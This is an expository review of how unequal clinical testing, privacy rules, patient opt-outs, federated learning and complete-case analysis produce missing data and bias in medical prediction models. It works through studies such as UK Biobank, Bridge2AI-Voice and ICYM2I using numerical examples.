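In *Electrolyte Testing Variability Among Critically Ill Children With Viral Bronchiolitis*, Snyder, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined 23,776 intensive care stays for this lung infection at 43 US children's hospitals. The share of stays with at least one electrolyte test, which measures salts in the blood, ranged from 47% to 100% across hospitals. Severely ill children were more likely to be tested. But after adjustment for severity, length of stay and other recorded characteristics, 32% of the remaining variation lay between hospitals. Local habits and default orders might explain this, but so might billing practices, and the data do not include clinicians' reasons.

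Emergency departments under the same guideline can still scan patients at very different rates. *Variability in head computed tomography use for minor head injury* (Dubucs, Balen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 631 patients who had fallen and hit their heads, at 63 French emergency departments under the same national guideline. The share who had a CT scan ranged from 45.5% in one region to 84.6% in another. Those two regions contributed only 22 and 13 patients, so the true range may be narrower, although the regional differences were statistically significant overall. How often a region scanned did not correlate significantly with how often its scans showed bleeding. The researchers suggest that some doctors did not yet know the guideline, which had changed the year before. Many older patients also cannot say whether they lost consciousness, and doctors may scan them to be safe.

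What a missing test implies about a patient's risk depends on how clinicians order tests. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are seriously ill. At the first, clinicians test 90% of the ill patients and 40% of the others, so 550 patients go untested, of whom 10 (1.8%) are ill. The second has few appointments and tests half of each group, so 500 patients go untested, of whom 50 (10%) are ill. A model that learned to associate a missing test with low risk at the first hospital would underestimate the risk of untested patients at the second by a factor of more than five.

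### Differences between groups at the same hospital

Raw testing rates reflect differences in medical need as well as differences in care. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) studied emergency visits at two US teaching hospitals. In Boston, White patients had a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits and Black patients in 60.5%. Matching visits on age, sex, main complaint and triage score shrank the gap from 9.1 to 1.7 percentage points. In Michigan, the gap after matching was 2.0 points.

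Matched White patients also had slightly more metabolic panels and blood cultures. But clinicians measured troponin, a marker of heart damage, about two percentage points more often in Black patients at both hospitals. Triage scores may be biased, but matching without them gave similar results. The study could not examine why clinicians ordered the tests.

A lower testing rate in one group can reflect unnecessary testing in another. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, analyzed 3.7 million emergency visits that ended in discharge with a common diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of a related test, and they suggest that White patients may have had more unnecessary tests. Whether Black patients had too few tests or White patients had too many matters for medical care, but in either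 case a model has fewer results for Black patients.

### How an untested patient becomes a healthy one

A test often supplies both an input to a model and the diagnosis the model learns to predict. Many sepsis models, for example, take their labels from definitions based on laboratory results, so a patient without those results counts as not having sepsis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship" and use "undertesting" for the narrower case in which one group has fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Developers label untested patients as negative because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else.

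If the test is accurate, then

P(labelled ill | group) = P(ill | group) × P(tested | ill, group).

Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups are ill, and clinicians test 90% of the ill patients in one group and 60% in the other. If untested patients are labeled healthy, the recorded disease rates will be 18% and 12%. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will underestimate risk in both groups, and by more in the group where fewer of the ill patients are tested. Recovering every missing input would not correct this, because the labels the model learns from would still be wrong.

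Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which low predicted risk discourages testing, and patients with missed diagnoses enter the next training set as healthy. *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* suggests a tool that could have this effect. It would use a model of past orders to prompt clinicians to reconsider a test when similar patients seldom had one. The same study found that testing differed by race and insurance. If some of that difference is undertesting, the prompts could further reduce testing for patients who already get too few tests.

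Undertesting does not always produce unequal AUROC. Chang and colleagues showed that no gap should arise if the groups have the same distribution of features and the same relation between features and disease, because the model then treats them alike. In simulations where one group had higher risk, undertesting that group widened the AUROC gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group left a gap of at most 0.01, even when clinicians missed nearly all of that group's ill patients. Gaps also appeared when the disease had different signs in each group and the rule for ordering tests did not match those signs, much as in the guideline scenario.

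These results assume that the tests are accurate and that the features perfectly separate ill from healthy patients. They also concern only ranking, so the undertested group could have lower sensitivity or poor calibration even if AUROC were equal.

The harm also depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, then trained models to recognize disease in images. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the images revealed little about group membership, because the correct labels from the other group improved predictions for both groups. Accuracy on the mislabelled group fell more when group membership was easy to detect. In multimodal data, the observation pattern can make groups easier to distinguish by revealing a patient's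 hospital.

### What measuring everyone reveals

Hospital records cannot show how many untested patients were ill, but a study that tests everyone can. UK Biobank, a research cohort, took blood from all its participants at enrolment, regardless of medical need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand et al., 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 32% of those with reduced kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia. Some of these people may not have needed a diagnosis, since a single borderline value can return to normal.

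The researchers trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, then used each model to select 10% of undiagnosed people for testing. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal values. For diabetes, non-white participants accounted for the whole shortfall. The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, compared with 89% for the model trained on blood results. But the model trained on blood results selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants to reach that figure, and only about 3% of those it selected had diabetic-range values.

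Over five years, doctors recognized anaemia more often in the most deprived participants than in the least deprived, by 11 percentage points, and more often in non-white participants than in white participants, by 14 points. Developers therefore cannot assume that missed diagnoses always make labels less complete for disadvantaged groups. Later diagnoses are also an unreliable check on a model, because the anaemia model that predicted them best was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia.

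Few developers have blood results for every patient. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) offers a way to estimate the diagnoses of untested patients during training instead of treating them all as negative. In synthetic data, this narrowed the difference between groups without reducing overall AUROC, with similar results on a sepsis task.

### Why training only on tested patients can reverse a ranking

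Leaving untested patients out of training avoids false negative labels, but it can create false patterns. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), and 50 of them have a heart condition that an ECG cannot detect. Doctors notice worrying symptoms and send 40 of those 50 for an invasive test, along with 40 of the other 950. Half of the tested patients have the condition, compared with 10 of the 920 untested patients (1.1%). If only 40% of tested patients with an abnormal ECG have the condition, a model trained on the tested patients using only their ECGs will predict a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one.

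Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found evidence of this reversal in real patients. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would need a stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. For patients who had not been catheterized, they used serious cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome, and the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two outcomes differ, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

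Scores varied widely with the diagnosis a model was trained to detect. On the same untested patients, models trained to detect several types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.310.

In simulations, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct the reversal by giving some tested patients more weight. This restored a useful ranking when the weights used both the ECG and the clinical information behind the doctors' decisions, but not when they used the ECG alone. They suggest adding symptoms and blood markers as inputs when a diagnosis depends on more than the ECG, which requires hospitals to record what made the doctor suspicious.

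## How privacy rules remove modalities from shared data, and what federated learning can recover

A hospital can record a modality and still leave it out of the data it shares, because privacy rules restrict some kinds of data more than others. A memory clinic might record every patient's speech, for example, but send researchers only the blood results and scans. Voice is then structurally absent from the researchers' dataset for that clinic's patients, just as if the clinic had no recording equipment.

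A clinic without recording equipment has no voice data for training or diagnosis. A clinic that cannot share its recordings still has them at diagnosis, but the model either has no voice encoder or has one trained only on data from other clinics' patients. Privacy rules therefore tend to cause a missingness shift in which a modality is scarcer in training than in practice.

### Why a voice is harder to share than a blood result

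Patients are easier to identify from some modalities than others. A sodium result is almost useless for identifying a patient because thousands of other people have the same one. But anyone who knows a patient can recognize their voice, and software can build an image of their face from the skin surface captured in a head MRI. A genome is unique to one person, except in identical twins, and clinical notes may mention a patient's village, employer or unusual accident.

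The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), does not restrict data that a hospital has de-identified. HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to do this. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. The Safe Harbor list affects modalities differently:

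| Modality | Most relevant entry on the list |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | None for the values, but test dates have to go |
| Voice recordings | Biometric identifiers, including voice prints |
| Head scans | Full-face photographs and comparable images |
| Genome | None by name; possibly "any other unique identifying" characteristic |
| Clinical notes | Names, dates, places and numbers within the text |

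Several of these entries are open to interpretation. The list includes voice prints, which are measurements used to recognize a speaker, but does not mention ordinary recordings. UMass Chan Medical School's *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA)* tells researchers to remove all voice recordings. Another hospital might pay for an expert's analysis and share some recordings. University hospitals can probably afford that more easily than small clinics, so two sites with the same equipment and under the same law may contribute different modalities.

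De-identification can also remove information that analysts need to study missing data. Safe Harbor allows only the year of a test, so a developer cannot tell a delayed scan from one that was ready at the first appointment. A hospital can avoid this problem by replacing dates with intervals, such as the number of days between appointment and scan. Safe Harbor also removes most geographic detail below the state level, which may have been the only indication of a patient's distance from a scanner.

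In Europe, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to genetic data, to all data concerning health, and to biometric data used to identify a person, so a blood result is protected just as a genome is. Because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, the modalities differ mainly in how easily a hospital can anonymize them. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) point out in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* that records are still personal data after names are replaced with codes. A hospital can reduce blood results to broad ranges and keep much of their diagnostic value, but it is hard to make a voice unrecognizable without losing the features a model would use. Countries can also add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so what a site can share depends partly on where it is.

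### The European opt-out and its dates

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU regulation that will let researchers and companies apply to a national body for access to health records. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Lawyers call using records for these purposes secondary use, as opposed to using them in the patient's own care.

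| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most data, and the right to opt out applies |
| March 2031 | Secondary use begins for genomic data and several other categories |
| March 2033 | Deadline for the European Commission to evaluate the opt-out |

The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* cites ordinary care records as an example of the 2029 group and genomic data as an example of the 2031 group. A developer who relied on this system in 2030 could obtain laboratory results but no genomes, even from hospitals that sequence every tumour. The gap might last beyond 2031 in some countries, because the regulation allows stricter national safeguards for a few categories, including genomic data. Developers can still obtain data through separate agreements with hospitals, which the regulation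 does not affect.

Article 71, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), gives everyone the right to opt out of secondary use of their health data at any time, without giving a reason, and to reverse that decision later. An opt-out applies only to access that the national body approves afterwards. Two developers who request the same hospital's records a year apart may therefore receive data on different sets of patients.

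A country may override opt-outs for certain public health tasks and for research of important public interest. Only public bodies, or organizations that carry out public health tasks or act for a public authority, can use this exception. They must also be unable to obtain equivalent data in time by other means. A company developing a diagnostic model on its own behalf could not use data from patients who opted out.

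An opt-out's effect on a dataset depends on what it covers. If people can only refuse to share everything, those who opt out are missing from the dataset entirely, and a count of missing modalities will not reveal their absence. But Misek and colleagues note that countries may allow people to opt out by category of data. Someone could then share laboratory results but not a genome, and the genome would be marked as a zero in that patient's observation pattern. This kind of absence is easier to study because the patient's other modalities give information about who refused.

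### Whether refusal depends on who the patient is

Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have depression, and 30% of them opt out of data sharing, compared with 10% of the other patients. The shared dataset then contains 860 patients, of whom 140, or 16%, have depression, although the true rate is 20%. A model that matches the shared data perfectly will underestimate risk at the clinic, where all 1,000 patients come for treatment. Testing the model on held-out shared data would not reveal the error, because the patients who opted out are missing from that data too.

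If people of one ethnicity opt out more often, but for reasons unrelated to their health, the missing data are MAR as long as the dataset records ethnicity. The disease rate within each group is then still correct, but the model has fewer examples from the group that opts out more. If people opt out because of their illness, the missing data are MNAR, and a full opt-out leaves no record from which to model the decision.

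Misek and colleagues warn that opt-outs can bias datasets and make them less representative. It is not yet possible to measure how strongly refusal under the EHDS will vary with age, ethnicity or deprivation, because the right to opt out does not apply until 2029. Even the direction is hard to guess, since people who distrust institutions may opt out more often, while people who struggle with websites and official letters may never learn that they can. Misek and colleagues recommend outreach to people with low digital or health literacy for this reason. A low opt-out rate in a deprived area would not necessarily mean that its residents are content to share their data, because some may not know they can refuse.

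They also suggest that access bodies could invite people to explain why they opted out. Answering would be voluntary, so the explanations would also have non-random gaps, and the most distrustful people might be the least likely to reply.

### What the Bridge2AI-Voice dataset shares and withholds

Bridge2AI-Voice, a North American project that collects voice recordings along with diagnoses and questionnaires, shows how much of one modality can be lost before clinical data are shared. Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues (2026) describe version 4.0.0 of the dataset in *Bridge2AI-Voice*. It contains 48,226 recordings from 1,370 adults at five sites in the United States and Canada. Most participants came from specialty clinics for voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorders, and 263 were controls.

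| Data | What a researcher can get |
|---|---|
| Pitch, loudness and summary acoustic measures | Available for nearly every recording |
| Spectrograms, which show how the energy at each frequency changes over time | 44,691 recordings, none of them free speech |
| Transcripts | Available for recordings other than free speech |
| Speaker embeddings, which characterize an individual voice | Withheld |
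| Original audio | Separate application with the institution's approval |

Access to the less sensitive data is also restricted. Researchers need credentials from PhysioNet, the repository that hosts the dataset, and have to sign its *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, which holds them to the security standards that the US National Institutes of Health wrote for genomic data. The project also removed every second time step from the spectrograms to make speakers harder to identify, so a model has less detail about rapid changes in the voice.

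The restriction on free speech affects 25.5 of the 189.7 hours of audio, or 13%. People choose their own words in these recordings and may mention a name or a place, so the project is withholding anything that captures what they said until it has reviewed the recordings further. Researchers still receive the pitch and loudness. This 13% may be especially important to a memory clinic, because free speech is where a listener would notice someone searching for words or drifting off the subject. An observation pattern that records "voice" as present would not show that this content is missing.

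Quality control creates a second gap. An automated review checks each recording's sound quality and whether it contains the requested task, and compares the output of two speech recognizers. The project dropped the recordings this review flagged, including 5,752 released in the previous version. If speech recognizers perform worse on slurred speech, the review would remove more recordings from the people whose illness affects their speech most, and those recordings would be missing not at random (MNAR). Bensoussan and colleagues do not report the exclusions by diagnosis.

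Another 19 people from the previous version are missing altogether. Some were removed because their eligibility, consent or data-sharing status changed, and others because none of their recordings passed the review. The release notes give only the combined total, so an analyst cannot tell how many people were removed for each reason.

The project labels its five sites A to E instead of naming them, and version 4.0.0 added a column that gives each participant's site. This compromise lets analysts compare sites and include site when modelling missing data, but nobody outside the project can look up a site's equipment or recruitment habits to find out why a gap exists.

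Children's recordings are in a separate dataset, which PhysioNet describes as covering 656 participants aged 2 to 17 from a single site. A developer who combined the two datasets could not easily separate the sound of a child's voice from the sound of that site's rooms and microphones. According to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026), the children's data are available for non-commercial research only, so a company that trained a voice model on the adult data might have no children in its training set.

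### One round of federated learning

Federated learning avoids some of these restrictions by sending the model to the data. Suppose Hospital A has 360 patients, Hospital B has 140 and Hospital C has 60. All three have clinical notes and blood results, but only A and B record patients' voices, and neither may share the recordings. The three hospitals train one model together, with an encoder for each modality and a shared fusion layer.

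A central server begins the round by sending every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' data for a few steps. Hospitals A and B can improve all three encoders, but Hospital C can improve only the encoders for notes and blood because its patients have no voice recordings. The hospitals then send their updated parameters (the numbers inside the model) back to the server, which averages them.

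In the common method, federated averaging, larger hospitals count for more. For the encoder of modality m, a sensible average includes only the set S(m) of hospitals that have the modality:

new encoder = Σ n(s) × encoder(s) / Σ n(s),

where both sums run over the hospitals s in S(m), and n(s) is the number of patients with that modality at hospital s.

| Part of the model | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
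|---|---|---|---|
| Notes encoder | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Blood encoder | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Voice encoder | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Fusion layer | 64% | 25% | 11% |

If the server averaged the voice encoder over all three hospitals, 11% of the result would be Hospital C's unchanged copy, which would slow learning without adding information. After averaging, the server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

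After many rounds, the voice encoder has learned from 500 patients whose recordings never left their hospitals. Hospital C benefits too, because its encoders for notes and blood have learned from 560 patients instead of 60.

### Why a small site with few modalities can do worst

The fusion layer is where Hospital C is likely to lose out. Suppose this layer multiplies the blood feature by a single weight. At Hospitals A and B the best weight is 1, because the voice recording supplies much of the same information. At Hospital C, where the blood result has to do more of the work, the best weight is 3. The server's average is

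(360 × 1 + 140 × 1 + 60 × 3) / 560 = 1.21.

Hospital C receives a model that makes far too little use of its patients' blood results. The model fits Hospitals A and B almost perfectly, so the average error across all patients is low. A separate fusion layer for patients without recordings would help, but it could learn from only Hospital C's 60 patients unless the developers also hid the recordings of some patients at A and B during training.

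Hospital C's patients may also differ in ways unrelated to modalities. If they arrive later in their illness, blood results may relate to diagnosis differently there, and 60 patients have little influence on what the shared model learns about that relationship.

Federated learning can recover only data that exist and that hospitals are allowed to use. It cannot supply a voice recording that Hospital C never made. It also would not restore the data of a patient who had opted out under the EHDS, because the opt-out covers processing data for secondary use, not only transferring them.

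Some information about patients still leaves the hospital. Wu and colleagues designed a version of federated learning that lets different organizations hold different modalities for the same patients. For example, an imaging centre might have the scans and a hospital the notes. For each patient, every organization calculates what its own modality adds to the risk score, and a coordinator sums these partial scores. One round of their simulation, with three groups of patients and four modality holders, exchanges about 28.5 kilobytes, and more than 90% of this relates to individual patients' scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers contain information about the records. Their method assumes that the participants do not collude, and it has no formal privacy guarantee.

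### How the hybrid federated simulation worked

Wu and colleagues tested their method on three simulated sites, which had 360, 140 and 60 training patients and 300 test patients each. One of the four modalities was always present, and the other three were missing at target rates of 10%, 25%, 35%, 50% or 65%. The researchers also varied how much the sites differed, both in their patients and in how the measurements related to the diagnosis. In the main design, the smallest site differed most from the others. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

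The method learns only how much weight to give each fixed feature. It trains no encoders, so the simulation does not test encoder averaging. The method adds two corrections to an ordinary classifier.

The first correction is a form of inverse probability weighting (IPW) that applies to modalities instead of whole patients. If a patient had a 50% chance of having a scan, the scan's contribution to the score counts double when it is present and zero when it is absent. Over many such patients the average contribution is right, provided that absence is MAR in this sense:

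P(scan present | scan contents, first modality, site) = P(scan present | first modality, site).

The simulation satisfies this condition because the researchers made absence depend only on the first modality and the site. They also estimated the chance of absence with the same type of formula that had generated it. Real refusals may not satisfy the condition. For example, a patient might decline a voice recording because their speech has deteriorated, which violates the condition unless the first modality already reveals the deterioration.

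The second correction gives more weight to sites where the model performs badly. A site's weight is proportional to

(share of patients) × exp(average error / ρ),

where a smaller ρ shifts more of the weight towards the worst site. The simulation used ρ = 0.06. Suppose the smallest site, with 10.7% of the patients, has an average error 0.08 higher than that of the other two. Its weight rises to 31%. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, its final weight was 30.3%.

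### What the simulation found

The main measure was AUROC at whichever site had the lowest. These are the results with 35% of the optional modalities missing and fairly large differences between sites:

| Method | Average over sites | Worst site |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on patients with every modality | 0.675 | 0.583 |
| Filling gaps with the average | 0.740 | 0.613 |
| IPW, with sites weighted by size | 0.736 | 0.612 |
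| IPW, with extra weight for the worst site | 0.723 | 0.622 |
| No modalities missing | 0.751 | 0.623 |

Giving extra weight to the worst-performing site raised its AUROC by 0.010 but lowered the average by 0.013. The gain is small, and whether it justifies the loss depends on how much one values equal accuracy across sites.

In the last row, where no modalities are missing, the worst site still reached only 0.623, about 0.01 more than when the researchers filled the gaps with averages. Missing modalities therefore explain very little of the worst site's disadvantage in this simulation. Most of it comes from differences between sites, which would remain even if every hospital could share all its data.

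The extra weight helped more as the differences between sites grew. It had almost no effect when the sites were alike. At the largest difference, it raised the worst site's AUROC from 0.486 to 0.535, a gain of 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.059). This was the method's largest gain over size-based weighting, but a model with an AUROC of 0.535 hardly does better than guessing and would be of no use to the patients at that site.

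The gain also depended on which site differed most from the others. When the researchers made the largest site the most different, the gain fell to 0.018 at the largest difference and disappeared at the smaller one. With three sites of equal size, the gains were 0.025 and 0.014. Size-based weighting already favours the largest site, so the correction adds less when that site is the most different.

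The method did not become more valuable as more data went missing. With 65% of the data missing, its advantage over size-based weighting was only 0.009, and it performed about as well as filling the gaps with averages. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) becomes unstable when a modality is rare, because a few unusual scans then carry very large weights.

Every simulated patient had at least an 8% chance of having each modality, so the results do not extend to a site like Hospital C, where voice is structurally absent.

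### Results on real sensor data

Wu and colleagues also used two public collections of recordings from wearable sensors and smartphones, in which a model has to recognize activities such as walking. They treated each of 10 people in the first collection as a site and divided volunteers in the second into five groups. Both collections were complete, so they removed 35% of the optional modalities, again under MAR. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an activity or reports one that did not occur.

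| Method | Worst site, first collection | Worst site, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 0.856 | 0.788 |
| IPW, with extra weight for the worst site | 0.857 | 0.787 |
| Predicting the missing modality, with extra weight for the worst site | 0.882 | 0.787 |
| No modalities missing | 0.953 | 0.826 |

The IPW version did no better than ordinary federated averaging. In the first collection, replacing IPW with a prediction of the missing modality raised worst-site macro-F1 by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.043), which closed about a quarter of the gap to complete data. The advantage of prediction over ordinary federated averaging was less certain (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.052). In the second collection, replacing IPW with prediction made no difference.

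The results are weak partly because the researchers tuned ρ on validation data, and the values that did best (0.12 and 0.20) give the worst site little extra weight. In a separate experiment with ρ fixed at 0.05, the extra weight raised worst-site macro-F1 in the first collection by 0.016 at 35% missing and by 0.020 at 65%. In the second collection, the gains were 0.001 and 0.004. A developer who tuned ρ in the usual way would not have chosen 0.05.

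These tests were also easier than a hospital's situation because the researchers used the complete recordings to work out how to summarize each modality, and removed data only afterwards. Hospitals with real gaps would have to work this out from whatever they had recorded, and a site with few recordings would contribute little.

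## What happens when patients with incomplete records are left out

The simplest way to deal with a missing modality is to drop every patient who lacks it. A developer who wants a model to use notes, blood results and MRI keeps only the patients with all three, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. This is often not a deliberate choice, because common regression commands in R, a statistics language, drop incomplete rows by default. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reviewed 158 studies from two political science journals. Of these, 80 stated or implied that incomplete cases had been dropped, while 11 described a model for filling in the missing values.

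Excluding patients who lack a whole modality can leave few patients. *Alzheimer's disease detection using data fusion with a deep supervised encoder* (Trinh, Shahbaba and colleagues, 2024) started with clinical records for 19,381 people from 46 US research centres, but only 1,419 of them also had an MRI within 18 months of a clinic visit. The study also had spinal fluid results for 1,628 people, but it did not combine all three modalities because so few people had them all. In CareBench, a benchmark of intensive care data, requiring every modality reduces the number of stays from 26,947 to 7,149.

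Of the 1,419 people with both clinical records and MRI, 84% were White. To tell whether the exclusions changed the mix of patients, one would have to compare this percentage with the one for all 19,381.

### How a group shrinks from 40% of patients to 17.5%

Suppose three sites have 1,000 patients each and differ in how often they perform MRI. One patient group, perhaps people on low incomes, mostly attends the sites that scan least often. Within each site, its members are as likely as other patients to be scanned.

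| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Group members | 100 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 (40%) |
| Share of patients with an MRI | 90% | 30% | 0% | |
| Complete cases | 900 | 300 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Group members among complete cases | 90 | 120 | 0 | 210 (17.5%) |

Complete-case analysis keeps only 210 of the 1,200 patients in the group, compared with 990 of the 1,800 other patients. No site treated the group differently, so an audit of any one site would find nothing wrong.

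The effect on the model depends on whether the groups need different predictions from the same data. If they do, a smaller group has less influence on the shared weights, as Hospital C did in federated learning. Suppose the best weight for a scan feature is 3 for the smaller group and 1 for everyone else. If all 3,000 patients had scans, the average would be 1.8, but the average over the complete cases is 1.35, which is even further from the group's best weight. If the best weight were the same for everyone, the group's smaller share would not bias it, but the model would still have fewer examples to learn from.

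### Counting some patients more than once

The 300 scanned patients at Site 2 have to represent 1,000, so each should count as 1,000/300 = 3.33 patients. Each scanned patient at Site 1 should count as 1.11. The weighted total is then 2,000 patients, and 500 of them (90 × 1.11 + 120 × 3.33) belong to the group.

This weighting raises the group's share from 17.5% to 25%, which is correct for Sites 1 and 2 but well below its 40% share across all three sites. Site 3 has 700 group members but no scans, so it has no complete records to count more heavily, and the weight for its patients would be 1/0, which is undefined.

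Each weight is one divided by the chance that such a patient has a complete record. This is inverse probability weighting (IPW), applied to whole patients instead of single modalities. Let R be 1 for a complete case and 0 otherwise, let C be the recorded facts that determine absence (here, the site), and let π(C) be the chance that R = 1 given C. If L is the model's error on a patient, then

E[R × L / π(C)] = E[ E[R | C] × E[L | C] / π(C) ] = E[L],

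where E means the average over all patients. The first step requires MAR: among patients with the same C, completeness must be unrelated to the error the model would make. In the second step, E[R | C] is the same as π(C), so the two cancel. That requires positivity, because one cannot divide by zero.

An analyst could get back to 40% by calculating the weights from group membership alone. Each group member with a scan would then count as 1,200/210 = 5.7 patients, and every other patient with a scan as 1.8. However, scans from Sites 1 and 2 would represent 700 people at Site 3. As with matching patients across hospitals, the data cannot show whether that is reasonable.

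### The same correction for training and testing

Choi and colleagues apply IPW to multimodal models in a method they call ICYM2I. A patient counts as complete if every modality and the diagnosis are on file. The method first estimates each patient's chance of being incomplete from C, which can include a modality that everyone has. It then trains the diagnostic model on complete cases with the loss

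weighted loss = observed loss / (1 − P(incomplete | C)).

The method assumes that data are missing at random (MAR) and that positivity holds. The researchers designed it to measure how well a model performs and how much each modality contributes, and do not expect it to improve the model's predictions.

The method is meant for a population in which every patient has every modality, on the reasoning that hospitals may start to collect a modality more often if a study shows it is useful. It therefore suits a health service deciding whether to scan everyone, but it does not estimate how well the model would work today at Site 3, where nobody has a scan.

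Weighting the training data does not correct the test data, which usually come from the same complete cases. Suppose the two groups are equally likely to be ill, and the model catches 60% of ill patients in the smaller group and 90% of the others. Here is what a developer would report as its overall sensitivity:

| Test patients | Group's share | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | 17.5% | 85% |
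| Complete cases, weighted by site | 25% | 82.5% |
| All 3,000 patients, if everyone had a scan | 40% | 78% |

For AUROC, the weights apply to pairs of patients, so if a model ranks an ill patient with weight 3 above a healthy patient with weight 2, that pair counts six times. Choi and colleagues tested correcting training, evaluation or both in simulations where they knew the right answer. Their estimates were closest to it when they corrected both.

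### How a useless input can score 0.80

One of their tests is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome Y is 1 when they differ, a rule known as XOR. Neither input predicts Y alone, but together they determine it. Under the published rule, X2 and Y are missing for 20% of cases when X1 = 0 and for 80% when X1 = 1. With 10,000 cases, the expected counts are:

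| X1 | X2 | Y | All cases | Complete cases | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1.25 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1.25 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2,500 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2,500 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |

Most complete cases have X1 = 0, and in those cases Y always equals X2, so 80% of complete cases with Y = 1 have X2 = 1, and 80% of those with Y = 0 have X2 = 0. If we randomly pick one complete case with Y = 1 and one with Y = 0, X2 ranks them correctly 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and ties 32% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

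On the full data, Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.49 for X2 alone, which is no better than guessing. The weights in the table make the counts in all four rows equal again, and X2 no longer appears predictive.

Something similar could happen in a clinic if a feature of a scan indicated disease in patients with an abnormal blood result but health in everyone else. If doctors mostly scanned patients with abnormal results, the feature would look useful even without the blood result, and it would mislead anyone who relied on it after scanning became routine.

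Complete cases can also make an input look less useful than it is. When Y is 1 only if both inputs are 1, X1 alone has an AUROC of 0.83 on the full data, 0.66 on complete cases and 0.83 after correction. (This 0.66 fits the reverse of the published rule, with most complete cases having X1 = 1. For XOR, the answer is 0.80 either way.)

The researchers also deleted data from two complete real datasets. In 10,166 clips from talks, used to predict laughter, the corrected estimates of each modality's contribution were consistently closer to the truth. In 9,000 internet memes, the correction made little difference until 70% of the text was missing, because the deletions had barely changed the mix of memes.

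### Chest X-rays and structural heart disease

Choi and colleagues asked whether adding a chest X-ray to an ECG helps detect structural heart disease, a group of conditions that includes faulty valves. They studied 98,397 adults who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound within a year at one urban academic health system. Diagnoses came from the ultrasound, and 20.56% of the patients had the disease. Only 12,587 patients (12.79%) had a chest X-ray, so each of them had to represent about eight people in the full group on average.

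The researchers estimated the chance of having an X-ray from the patient's ECG, age and sex. They then divided the information that the two modalities carry about the diagnosis into four parts. Unique information is available from only one modality, shared information from either, and complementary information only from the two together, as in XOR. The preprint of the paper gives these results:

| | Complete cases | After correction |
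|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ECG alone | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, X-ray alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, both | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Information unique to the ECG | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Information unique to the X-ray | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shared information | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Complementary information | 0.00 | 0.01 |

After correction, the X-ray's unique share of the total information falls from about 5% to 1.8%, and the researchers conclude that chest X-rays are not independently useful for this diagnosis. But the amount of unique information is 0.01 both before and after correction. Its share falls only because the estimate of shared information becomes almost five times as large.

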